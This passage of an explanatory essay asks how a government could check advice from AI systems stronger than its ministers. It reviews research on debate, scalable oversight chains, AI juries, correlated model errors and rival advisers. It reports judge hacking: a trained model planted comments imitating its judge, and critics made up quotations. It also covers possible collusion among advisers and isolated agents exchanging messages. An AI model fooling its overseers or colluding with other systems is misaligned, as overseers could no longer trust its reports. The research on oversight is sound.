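A government might hand the judging to an AI system that is weaker than its adviser but easier to trust. Carro and colleagues had eight AI models judge the same debates. Without any instruction about what to believe, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. Three other commercial models showed no reliable change. None of the three small open models improved, and the smallest, Google's Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per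 cent.

The models' training data probably already contained the relevant facts, which would explain why most models began well above the human participants and had less to gain. Rahman and colleagues got better results by telling GPT-4o to judge as a person with a given age, politics and set of beliefs. These AI judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 69.8 per cent for GPT-4o without a persona. When Carro and colleagues tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4, its accuracy ended near 50 per cent.

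Elasky and colleagues give the most specific account of when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, an AI system proposes an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, another copy of the same system acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The judge sees the whole problem, so the debaters have no hidden text to reveal. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

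Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of debater and judge. In three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two it made no difference. In the three successes, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two failures, neither was true. In one of them, the judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed when it heard only the proposer. Once a critic joined in, that share fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

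Where debate worked, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so its responsiveness rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. Nearly all of this gain came from the critic's first statement. Later rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts and did not improve responsiveness. For a government judging one recommendation, a single independent critique may be almost as good as a long debate and take much less work.

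In the three successful pairings, the judge's score also came within three points of the critic's. The judge did check, but the quality of its decision still depended on the quality of the critic. Before relying on a critic, a cabinet could test it on old questions with known answers to see whether it does better than ministers alone, which it probably would. Ministers could check its objections about the price of aircraft, but on the monsoon they would be in the position of gpt-oss-20B, with nothing to add to what the critic told them.

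### Oversight across a growing gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between a trusted overseer and a system that tries to defeat it, and gave AI models ratings like those of chess players. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

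In the debate game, the overseer is the judge and wins by picking the correct side. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general ability were better judges, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In another game, where one model hides a flaw in a computer program and the other looks for it, greater ability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model looking for it. This evidence suggests that debate is one of the more promising games for an overseer.

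Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. As an invented example, suppose that the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally strong, and that the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer.

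| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the whole chain holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps make each link in the chain safer but add links, so there is a best step length, and here even the best chain fails two times in three. Using the strengths they measured and a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the three other games. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's lead may overstate its advantage, because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The estimate also assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other.

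### Training against a judge

None of the debaters described so far had trained to persuade the judges they faced. Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, and a system rewarded for every favourable verdict may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of finding right answers. This problem, called judge hacking, affects any method that rewards approval, including consultancy.

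In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, and its verdicts supplied the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments in its solutions that imitated the judge. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments when training was less than a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

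The researchers then added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent, and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the earlier peak and that result. The gain of two points is small, but the stability matters more, because without the correct answers nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and stop the training there.

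The critic can hack the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Adding a round in which the solver could reply largely restored accuracy, although the solver used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

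A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears on whether the truth is easier to argue for. They rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from. A climate adviser with a correct but complicated case might have the same trouble convincing ministers.

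*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) studied what determines how badly a judge is fooled. The experiments had no debate and used very small models on school mathematics. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28. The trained model got every step right until it added these numbers and got 31 instead of 41, and a judge several times its size accepted the answer.

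Wang tested twelve pairings of model and judge. He set each judge's standard so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers at the start, which allows its initial responsiveness to be calculated. The best judge for the smaller model began by accepting 16 per cent of wrong answers, for a responsiveness of 0.64. Late in training it accepted 47 per cent, so its responsiveness could be at most 0.53, even if it accepted every right answer. A weaker judge went from accepting 45 per cent of wrong answers to accepting 99 per cent, which limited its final responsiveness to at most 0.01. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 9 per cent.

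Kenton and colleagues write that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the system it judges. On that view, the gap between them is what matters. Wang found that the extent of the hacking depended more on how well the judge could tell right from wrong answers in the first place. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the model, so we learn little from the study about judges that are far behind. But if Wang is right, a government should worry about how well its ministers can tell good climate arguments from bad ones, not only about how far ahead the adviser is.

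### From accuracy to authority

Most of the results above are accuracy figures on two-way questions, which can be converted into responsiveness. If half the recommendations are sound, accuracy is the average of the share of sound ones approved and the share of unsound ones refused, and responsiveness is twice the accuracy minus one. The 57.6 per cent accuracy in the main human experiment therefore gives a responsiveness of about 0.15.

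A capable adviser would be right much more than half the time, so a government would also want to know how much risk remains after the judge approves a recommendation. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of recommendations are unsound and that the judge is equally accurate on sound and unsound ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, a judge with 57.6 per cent accuracy approves about 42 of the 100 unsound ones and about 5,702 of the 9,900 sound ones. The risk that an approved recommendation is unsound is therefore about 0.74 per cent, roughly a quarter lower than before the judge's review.

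The table does the same for the other results.

| Judges and method | Accuracy | Responsiveness | Risk after approval, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one consultant (Carro and colleagues) | 48.8% | −0.03 | 1.05% |
| People, one consultant (Rahman and colleagues) | 60.0% | 0.21 | 0.75% |
| People, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 0.15 | 0.74% |
| Three people, debate and weighted votes (Carro and colleagues) | 65.3% | 0.31 | 0.53% |
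| People, debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 0.40 | 0.43% |
| People, debate about a hidden text (Khan and colleagues, best result) | 88% | 0.76 | 0.14% |

The second row uses the approval rates that Rahman and colleagues observed, 84 and 63 per cent. When people approve most advice of either kind, their approval is weaker evidence that the advice is good, so the risk stays higher than 60 per cent accuracy alone would imply.

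The acceptable risk depends on the stakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unsound programme would lose 1,000 times what a sound one would gain. The programme is then worth approving only if the risk that it is unsound is below about 0.1 per cent. To reduce the risk from 1 per cent to that level, a single judge would need about 91 per cent accuracy, more than any group of human judges in the table reached. Unanimous approval by eight judges with 57.6 per cent accuracy would also reduce it enough if their errors were independent, but eight such judges would unanimously approve only about 1 per cent of sound recommendations. A simple majority of about 77 such judges, again with independent errors, would work as well as one judge with 91 per cent accuracy. Real judges who had read the same debate would probably share some of its misleading impressions, so the majority vote would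 need more than 77 of them.

At those stakes, a cabinet that followed its calculations would refuse the programme whether its ministers found for or against the adviser, and at low stakes it would approve either way. If the initial risk is 1 per cent, a debate verdict that is 57.6 per cent accurate changes the right decision only if the possible loss is between about 73 and 134 times the gain. At 70.1 per cent accuracy, the range widens to between about 42 and 232 times.

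The climate decision could fall inside or outside such a range. On the harsher of the scores used earlier, the aerosol programme is the better choice only if the monsoon has more than a 90 per cent chance of holding. Suppose ministers put the chance at 85 per cent before a debate, and the adviser wins the debate. If their judgement is as good as that of the people in Carro's main experiment, they should raise the chance to 88.5 per cent and still reject the programme. If it is as good as that of Rahman's participants, they should raise it to 93 per cent and could approve the programme. They would need to know which group they resembled when judging the monsoon question, and tests on other subjects could not establish that.

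### What the experiments leave untested

In the two studies with human judges, human experts could have checked any of the claims. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about the topics than the participants, but not more than everyone. Kenton and colleagues caution that oversight may fail differently when people judge a system far beyond human ability than when one AI model judges another with similar training. Carro and colleagues add that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe ordinary debates and not the worst case, in which a system searches for misleading claims.

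Every experiment also needed an answer key to measure accuracy, and the monsoon question has none. Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive or flattering arguments will be harder to tell from sound ones where no clear-cut answer exists. Researchers could get somewhat closer to the monsoon question by holding debates on next season's rainfall, since nobody would know the answer until after the judges ruled. Like the adviser's own track record, these debates would leave out effects that take decades to appear.

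Judges in the experiments also had only to choose between two statements or rule on one proposed answer, whereas the cabinet has three programmes and could ask for others. If it held a knockout, two programmes drawn by lot would debate and the winner would then debate the third. With judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time, the best programme would win about 41 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for drawing lots. Adding more programmes would mean more debates and more chances for the best one to lose.

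Some of the untested conditions might favour the cabinet. The sessions in Rahman's study took about 11 minutes each, and the judges were paid participants recruited online, not officials who would have to answer for the result. Ministers could spend months on a debate, call their own witnesses and send staff to check the disputed records. None of these studies measured how much these steps would improve accuracy.

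## Independent rival advisers

In most experiments on debate, the rules made the two AI systems disagree, so the judge learned nothing from the fact that they disagreed. Rival advisers each recommend what they think best, so they may agree. If three systems from different developers all recommend the aerosol programme, the cabinet learns something without following any of the modelling. How much it learns depends on the advisers' goals and on whether one mistake could have misled all three.

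### Rivals who can prove what they say

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advisers with a stake in the decision. In their model, an adviser can be vague or leave facts out, but it cannot get away with a false statement because the decision-maker can check whatever it states. One adviser may then be enough. If the cabinet knows that the adviser has seen the aircraft contracts, and assumes the worst about any missing price, the adviser gains by showing every price that is better than the worst.

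That strategy works only if the cabinet knows which facts are missing, which it doesn't need to know when it has rival advisers. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a decision-maker who believes whatever it sees can reach the decision it would have made with all the facts, provided that for every wrong decision at least one adviser prefers the right one. That adviser has a reason to produce the evidence. If the aircraft cost three times the estimate, a system that favours the emissions programme will publish the contracts. The system's motives don't matter, because anyone can read the contracts.

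The result does not hold when advisers cannot prove their claims. For example, no adviser can prove how the monsoon will behave in year forty, so a rival cannot refute a false forecast even if it has reason to. Rivalry also fails if every adviser prefers the same wrong decision, since none would gain by correcting it.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole ask in *Advocates* (1999) why an organisation would pay two people to argue opposite sides when it could ask one neutral person to investigate both. Their answer concerns how hard people search for evidence. Suppose there may be evidence for expanding the aerosol programme and evidence for cancelling it, and a search for either succeeds half the time. The cabinet cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can pay only according to the decision it reaches. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the programme continues unchanged,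 just as if both had failed.

Suppose there is one search for evidence on each of two sides, each search succeeds half the time, and the course changes only if exactly one succeeds. A single investigator paid a fee for any change of course would earn it half the time whether it searched once or twice, so it skips the second search. Now suppose there are two advocates, and each earns a fee only if its own side wins. An advocate that searches wins a quarter of the time, when its search succeeds and the other's fails. One that doesn't search never wins, so a large enough fee makes both search. An AI adviser doesn't tire of searching, but one trained on the single investigator's kind of reward could also learn to skip the second search. Dewatripont and Tirole also assume that the evidence is hard information. An advocate that could invent evidence would have no need to search for it.

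### Rivals who can prove nothing

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser to the earlier model, in which a biased adviser reports on the right scale for the programme and the cabinet can verify nothing. Both advisers know the right scale, the cabinet knows both biases, and the second adviser hears the first one's report before giving its own. If both advisers want a larger programme than the cabinet does, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If one wants a larger programme and the other a smaller one, consulting both is always better. A single round of reports still cannot give the cabinet the right scale in every case, but adding a round of rebuttal can.

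In this model, two advisers with the same leaning are of little use because the second can hear the first. If the first exaggerates a little, the second has no reason to correct it, because it also wants a larger programme. The outcome can be different if neither sees the other's figure before reporting and the cabinet adopts the lower one. Suppose the right scale is 0.5 and both advisers would like 0.6. If the first reports 0.5, the second cannot raise the result by reporting 0.6 and would only lower it by reporting 0.4. The second therefore loses nothing by reporting 0.5, and the cabinet gets the right figure.

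This rule is easy to defeat. If both advisers add 0.1, the lower report is 0.6, which is what both wanted, so neither has a reason to lower its report. They might do this by agreement, or just because one company trained them both in the same way.

Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) is about decisions with more than one dimension. Suppose the cabinet must choose both the scale of the aerosol programme and the amount to spend on closing coal plants. One adviser wants a larger fleet than the cabinet does but agrees with it about coal. The other wants to spend more on coal closures but agrees about the fleet. The cabinet can ask each adviser only about the matter on which they agree, and follow both answers. More generally, Battaglini shows that two advisers can reveal everything, however large their biases, if the biases point in different directions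 and the range of possible facts has no limits.

Krishna and Morgan's result and Battaglini's both hold even when the principal can prove nothing, but they depend on other strong assumptions. The cabinet has to know which way each adviser leans. It could learn something about this from tests like Park's, in which the researcher varies the pressure on a model and records what it recommends. Both results also assume that the advisers know the facts exactly, so any gap between their reports is a sign that one of them is lying. Two honest climate systems would never produce identical rainfall figures for year forty. A cabinet that saw 0.5 from one and 0.55 from the other couldn't tell a small lie from an ordinary difference in modelling.

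### How a layperson chooses between experts

Without assuming any known biases, Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence, which the table applies to AI advisers.

| Goldman's source | How it helps with human experts | How it works with AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | A novice may notice that one expert never answers an objection | Weak, because a capable system can answer smoothly whether or not it is right |
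| Agreement from other experts | Useful if the others judged the matter for themselves | Depends on how many errors the systems share |
| Appraisals by people who assess experts, including qualifications | Universities and professional bodies test their members | Test scores and government evaluations exist, but mostly for questions with known answers |
| Interests and biases | A novice can find out who pays an expert | The developer's interests are fairly visible, but what the system learned in training is less so |
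| Track record | Some predictions, such as eclipses, are easy for anyone to check later | Good for short-term forecasts, but there is no record for fifty-year ones |

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best source of evidence, and they probably are for AI advisers too, even though an adviser could behave well only on the questions that count towards its score. His most useful point here is that a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's word. A second opinion counts only if the person giving it would have been less likely to agree had the first opinion been wrong. A second AI adviser with a responsiveness of zero therefore adds nothing, even if it has examined every page.

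The political scientist Alexander George wanted American presidents to hear rival recommendations routinely. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he argued that competition between advisers improves decisions only if no adviser has far more information, analytical staff, standing or skill at persuasion than the others, the president takes part, and there is enough time for real argument. George also wanted a custodian of the process, an official who would strengthen the weaker advocates, find someone to argue for a neglected option and arrange independent evaluations when necessary.

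A government with several AI advisers could use much of George's process. A custodian with no preferred policy could give the weakest system more computing time and order a full case for an option that none of the systems backed. This would improve the advice that reaches the cabinet. But George's presidents could follow an argument about foreign policy once they heard it made well, whereas a cabinet given three monsoon forecasts it cannot check would still have to decide which one to believe.

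### One mistake made three times

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose half of each adviser's errors come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in rainfall records that all three used in training. The shared cause misleads all three at once 5 per cent of the time, so they are wrong together about fifty times as often, although each adviser is as accurate as before.

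The table shows how likely a unanimous answer is to be wrong.

| Number of advisers who all agree | Chance they are wrong, independent errors | Chance they are wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 8.3% |
| 30 | Practically zero | 21% |

The last column rises as the panel grows. Thirty advisers who made only their own occasional mistakes would include at least one dissenter about 80 per cent of the time. If all thirty agree, it is therefore more likely that something has misled them all, and a cabinet should be a little uneasy.

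#### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random choice among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed.

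Some of this agreement may have an innocent explanation, since a wrong option can tempt anyone and a mistake in the answer key can make good models appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested models on 46 hard science questions and found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some errors that each gave consistently when asked repeatedly. All four models in the test missed six of the questions. The paper lists flawed questions, shared training data and shared misconceptions among the possible causes, and describes the test as exploratory.

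Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity between models that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. They found that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable, and that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51. A government that asked one AI system to choose the best of several advisers might therefore get the one most similar to that system.

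#### Juries of AI systems

A panel of advisers would be worth having even if they shared some errors, as long as their errors were independent enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

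By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r provide as many effective votes as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation among these models was about 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. For advisers that are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a shared cause behind roughly 42 per cent of each one's errors, so the assumption of half in the example above is only slightly pessimistic.

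Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 people gave it, and he deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93 per cent of the time.

Building the systems differently may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. The study took Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and compared them with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. Those verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. Human graders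 had disagreed with one another on most of these items, so some of the errors may again be matters of opinion. A jury combining the judges was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found the same limit with small models that marked answers against a reference solution. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and juries of three raised that by about 0.06 percentage points.

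*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could find faulty steps in long mathematical solutions, scoring them out of 100 for finding the faults while leaving sound steps alone. The best of five small and medium-sized models scored 65.4 alone, but the five together scored 80.8 after a moderated discussion. Three separate runs of a single model together scored 13 points higher than the best of those runs. The gain was much smaller for a jury that included GPT-5.4, which scored 84.4, compared with 83.9 for GPT-5.4 alone.

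The results probably differ because the advisers made different kinds of error. Wang and colleagues found that simple majority voting did badly because the jurors seldom flagged the same step, while a pooled list of every juror's objections captured most of the gain. Each juror missed some faults that others caught. In Kohli's task, all nine judges considered the same single question and made the same misjudgement. A cabinet would probably get more from rival advisers by asking each to list what is wrong with the others' recommendations than by counting their votes. The list helps most where ministers' staff can check the items on it.

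A government can also choose advisers that differ from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open questions. Texts with similar patterns save more space when compressed together. On ten unrelated tests, shared errors beyond chance were about half as common among the pairs whose texts looked most different as among the pairs that looked most alike (0.086 against 0.167 on the paper's scale). Differences in the meaning of the answers were almost no help in predicting shared errors. The relation was modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

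### Whether rivals would collude

Advisers might also give the same false answer on purpose. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people could prevent very capable AI systems from colluding by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, restricting what they can say to one another, and rewarding any system that exposes another's deception. A conspiracy needs every member to keep silent, so each additional system makes it more likely to be exposed. If each of twenty systems had a 90 per cent chance of keeping silent, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep silent is about 12 per cent.

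Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, objected that this underestimates the systems. He expects twenty entities much smarter than people to find a way to cooperate if they would all gain more from it than from betraying one another. They could model one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People could not join the deal because they cannot predict the systems well enough. The systems would not need to share goals, since each only has to gain more from the deal than from exposing it.

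Drexler did not accept this as an argument against his proposal. He said that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem with stated assumptions, not just a general claim about smart entities. He also thinks of intelligence as a capacity to perform tasks, which does not require a mind with its own plans. A language model that learned to predict text has no obvious stake in another model's success.

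The two disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky said he could believe that some fairly weak systems built with present methods would fail to cooperate with each other, but asked how they could prevent a disaster from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could help design, plan and test defences in advance. Another participant suggested giving some systems goals opposed to the others'. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but said nobody could set goals that precisely with current training methods.

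Much of this dispute again depends on whether the systems are independent. Twenty systems that reason alike will tend to make the same choice about whether to speak up, so the secret holds nearly 90 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent. The cabinet's problem is also narrower than Yudkowsky's, because it wants an honest forecast, and systems without long-term goals would have little to gain from lying together about rainfall. But nobody can yet confirm that a given system has no such goals.

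Keeping advisers apart is also difficult in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages. A cabinet could test the separation by giving each adviser a slightly different value for some harmless figure, such as the length of a runway, and checking whether that value appears in the other advisers' reports. This would catch careless copying, but it would miss advisers that coordinated carefully.

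Even if one adviser reported a conspiracy, that would help only if ministers believed it over the others. A record of messages between the advisers could settle the matter because ministers could verify it. If the adviser said only that its rivals were lying about the monsoon, the accusation would be as hard to check as the forecasts.

### Two games of chess with lying advisers

Chess can test whether people can use advisers who know more than they do and may be lying. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training two kinds of AI adviser, one to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was giving the advice.

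They also worked out when a player who cannot judge advice at all should follow it anyway. If a prize is behind one of three doors and the adviser knows which, following the advice blindly is better than guessing as long as the chance that the adviser is honest exceeds one in three. The cabinet has more to lose than a prize, so on the harsher of the earlier scores it would need to be more than 90 per cent sure that an adviser recommending the aerosol programme was right.

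In 2023 a group of volunteers tried the idea with people as advisers. *Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, describes a player who had to beat a computer somewhat stronger than himself with the help of three better players. Two of them were secretly trying to make him lose. He won in about two and a half hours. Afterwards, he thought one of the liars was 70 per cent likely to be the honest adviser.

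The liars had mostly given good advice to win the player's trust, and the opponent's play collapsed before they could exploit it. At one point, all three advisers seem to have thought the same queen move was best, but one of the liars talked the player out of it by inventing a danger that the queen might be trapped. Later computer analysis showed that the danger was real and the move a mistake, so the lie saved the game. The player refused the honest adviser's suggestion to give up a pawn for an easily won position because it looked like sabotage.

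He won by judging the moves, mostly without trying to work out who was honest. He avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. That approach requires some ability to tell whether a suggested move is good.

In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. He was confused about the notation and thought there was only one liar. Near the end, with time running out, one adviser urged him to take a rook, and the honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder. The player took the rook and soon lost. He said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who recommended it was lying. The honest adviser had also struggled to explain his suggestions, because the player could follow a line only a move or two ahead, so everyone had to argue in generalities.

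Two games are too few to establish a rate, and one win and one loss is the most likely result of two coin tosses. The players, opponents and time pressure also differed between the games, so the larger gap in skill may not explain the loss. The organiser later wrote that he never got beyond two games. A larger series could vary the gap in skill while keeping the clock and the opponent fixed. It could also include games with three honest advisers, to measure how much good advice a suspicious player rejects.

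The second game is still a useful warning about the climate decision. Identifying the liar did not save the player, because he had no move of his own and no time to find one. A cabinet that distrusted one of its advisers could be in the same position if warming had continued for years and no other programme was ready.

### Three advisers on one climate decision

Suppose the government asks three separately built systems to recommend a climate programme, and all three recommend aerosol injection. Their agreement is good evidence on facts that leave records, such as the price of aircraft, and the contracts can confirm it. It is weaker evidence on the monsoon, because all three probably learned from the same published climate research and the same rainfall records, none of which covers decades of deliberately dimmed sunlight. A gap in that research would mislead all three. The custodian could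 ask each adviser which data its forecast depends on most, then have it repeat the forecast without the sources all three share. If the new forecasts differed, the original agreement was weak evidence.

The government can also measure shared errors directly by asking all three systems the same few hundred short-term forecasting questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong. This doesn't require anyone to understand the modelling. At the error rates used above, a hundred questions would usually be enough to tell independent advisers from ones that share half their errors. Like other tests on short-term forecasts, this one doesn't cover effects that take decades to appear.

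Disagreement between advisers proves that at least one of them is wrong only if they answered the same question. Two systems might make identical forecasts but rank the options differently because they disagree about how many farms a life is worth. The cabinet should therefore decide how much each outcome matters and give all three systems those weights before it compares their rankings.

Suppose the advisers then put the chance of the monsoon holding at 95, 92 and 60 per cent. On the milder scores, the aerosol programme needs more than a 50 per cent chance. All three estimates exceed that, so the cabinet can approve the programme without resolving the disagreement. On the harsher scores, it needs more than 90 per cent. The cabinet would then approve the programme if it followed the majority of advisers, but refuse it if it averaged their estimates, which gives 82 per cent. Ministers ought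 to choose between these rules before they see the estimates. If the two optimistic systems have often been wrong together, they should also count for little more than one.

Requiring all three advisers to agree would be the cautious rule, but it would let a single biased adviser block any sound programme indefinitely. If each adviser independently made errors 10 per cent of the time, the cabinet would also reject 27 per cent of sound programmes.

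Rivals may help most with options that the first adviser left out. In the earlier example, the cabinet wanted a programme at 0.4 on a scale where no change was 0, and an adviser that wanted the largest programme could offer 0.8 and get it. A rival that preferred no change could win by offering 0.1, which is closer to what the cabinet wants. The first adviser would then have to offer less than 0.7 to win, and continued competition would move both offers towards 0.4. A rival that also wanted a large programme would have no reason to offer anything better for the cabinet than 0.8. So a cabinet that receives three nearly identical menus may have three advisers with the same leaning, and it should have someone draw up a fourth. Ministers also need to see roughly where each offer lies, which is easier for a programme's size and length than for its side effects.

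The advisers' independence depends on who builds them. Three systems from one company would share training data, methods and commercial interests. Systems from different companies can also be more closely related than they look. Rao and Callison-Burch note that Perplexity's Decider, which they also tested, learned partly from examples that an OpenAI model had labelled. *Building Political Superintelligence* points out that AI agents run on infrastructure belonging to the companies that built the models, and that a company can change its agent's behaviour at any time. A government that tested its three advisers for shared errors in March could not assume it had the same three in June, unless its contracts fixed the versions or it ran the systems on its own machines.

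Advisers' financial interests can also bias their advice. If the company behind an adviser hoped to run the aerosol fleet for fifty years, its system would have the leaning that rivals are meant to expose, and so might a competitor's system if its company hoped for the same contract. Paying a fixed fee whatever the system recommends removes part of the incentive. The government could add a bonus for each error an adviser finds in a rival's report, provided government staff confirm it. This applies Dewatripont and Tirole's reasoning to the parts of the advice that people can check.

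The most useful rival might be one that the government doesn't pay for. Aerosol injection would dim the sun over every country, including those whose farmers depend on the monsoon. Their governments have strong reasons to look for a flaw in the forecast, and could build or hire their own systems to do it. The cabinet would know that these advisers were biased against the programme, and in Krishna and Morgan's model a second adviser is worth consulting when it has a known bias in the opposite direction from the first. But these systems may have been trained on the same climate research as the first adviser, and their forecasts could contain the same error.
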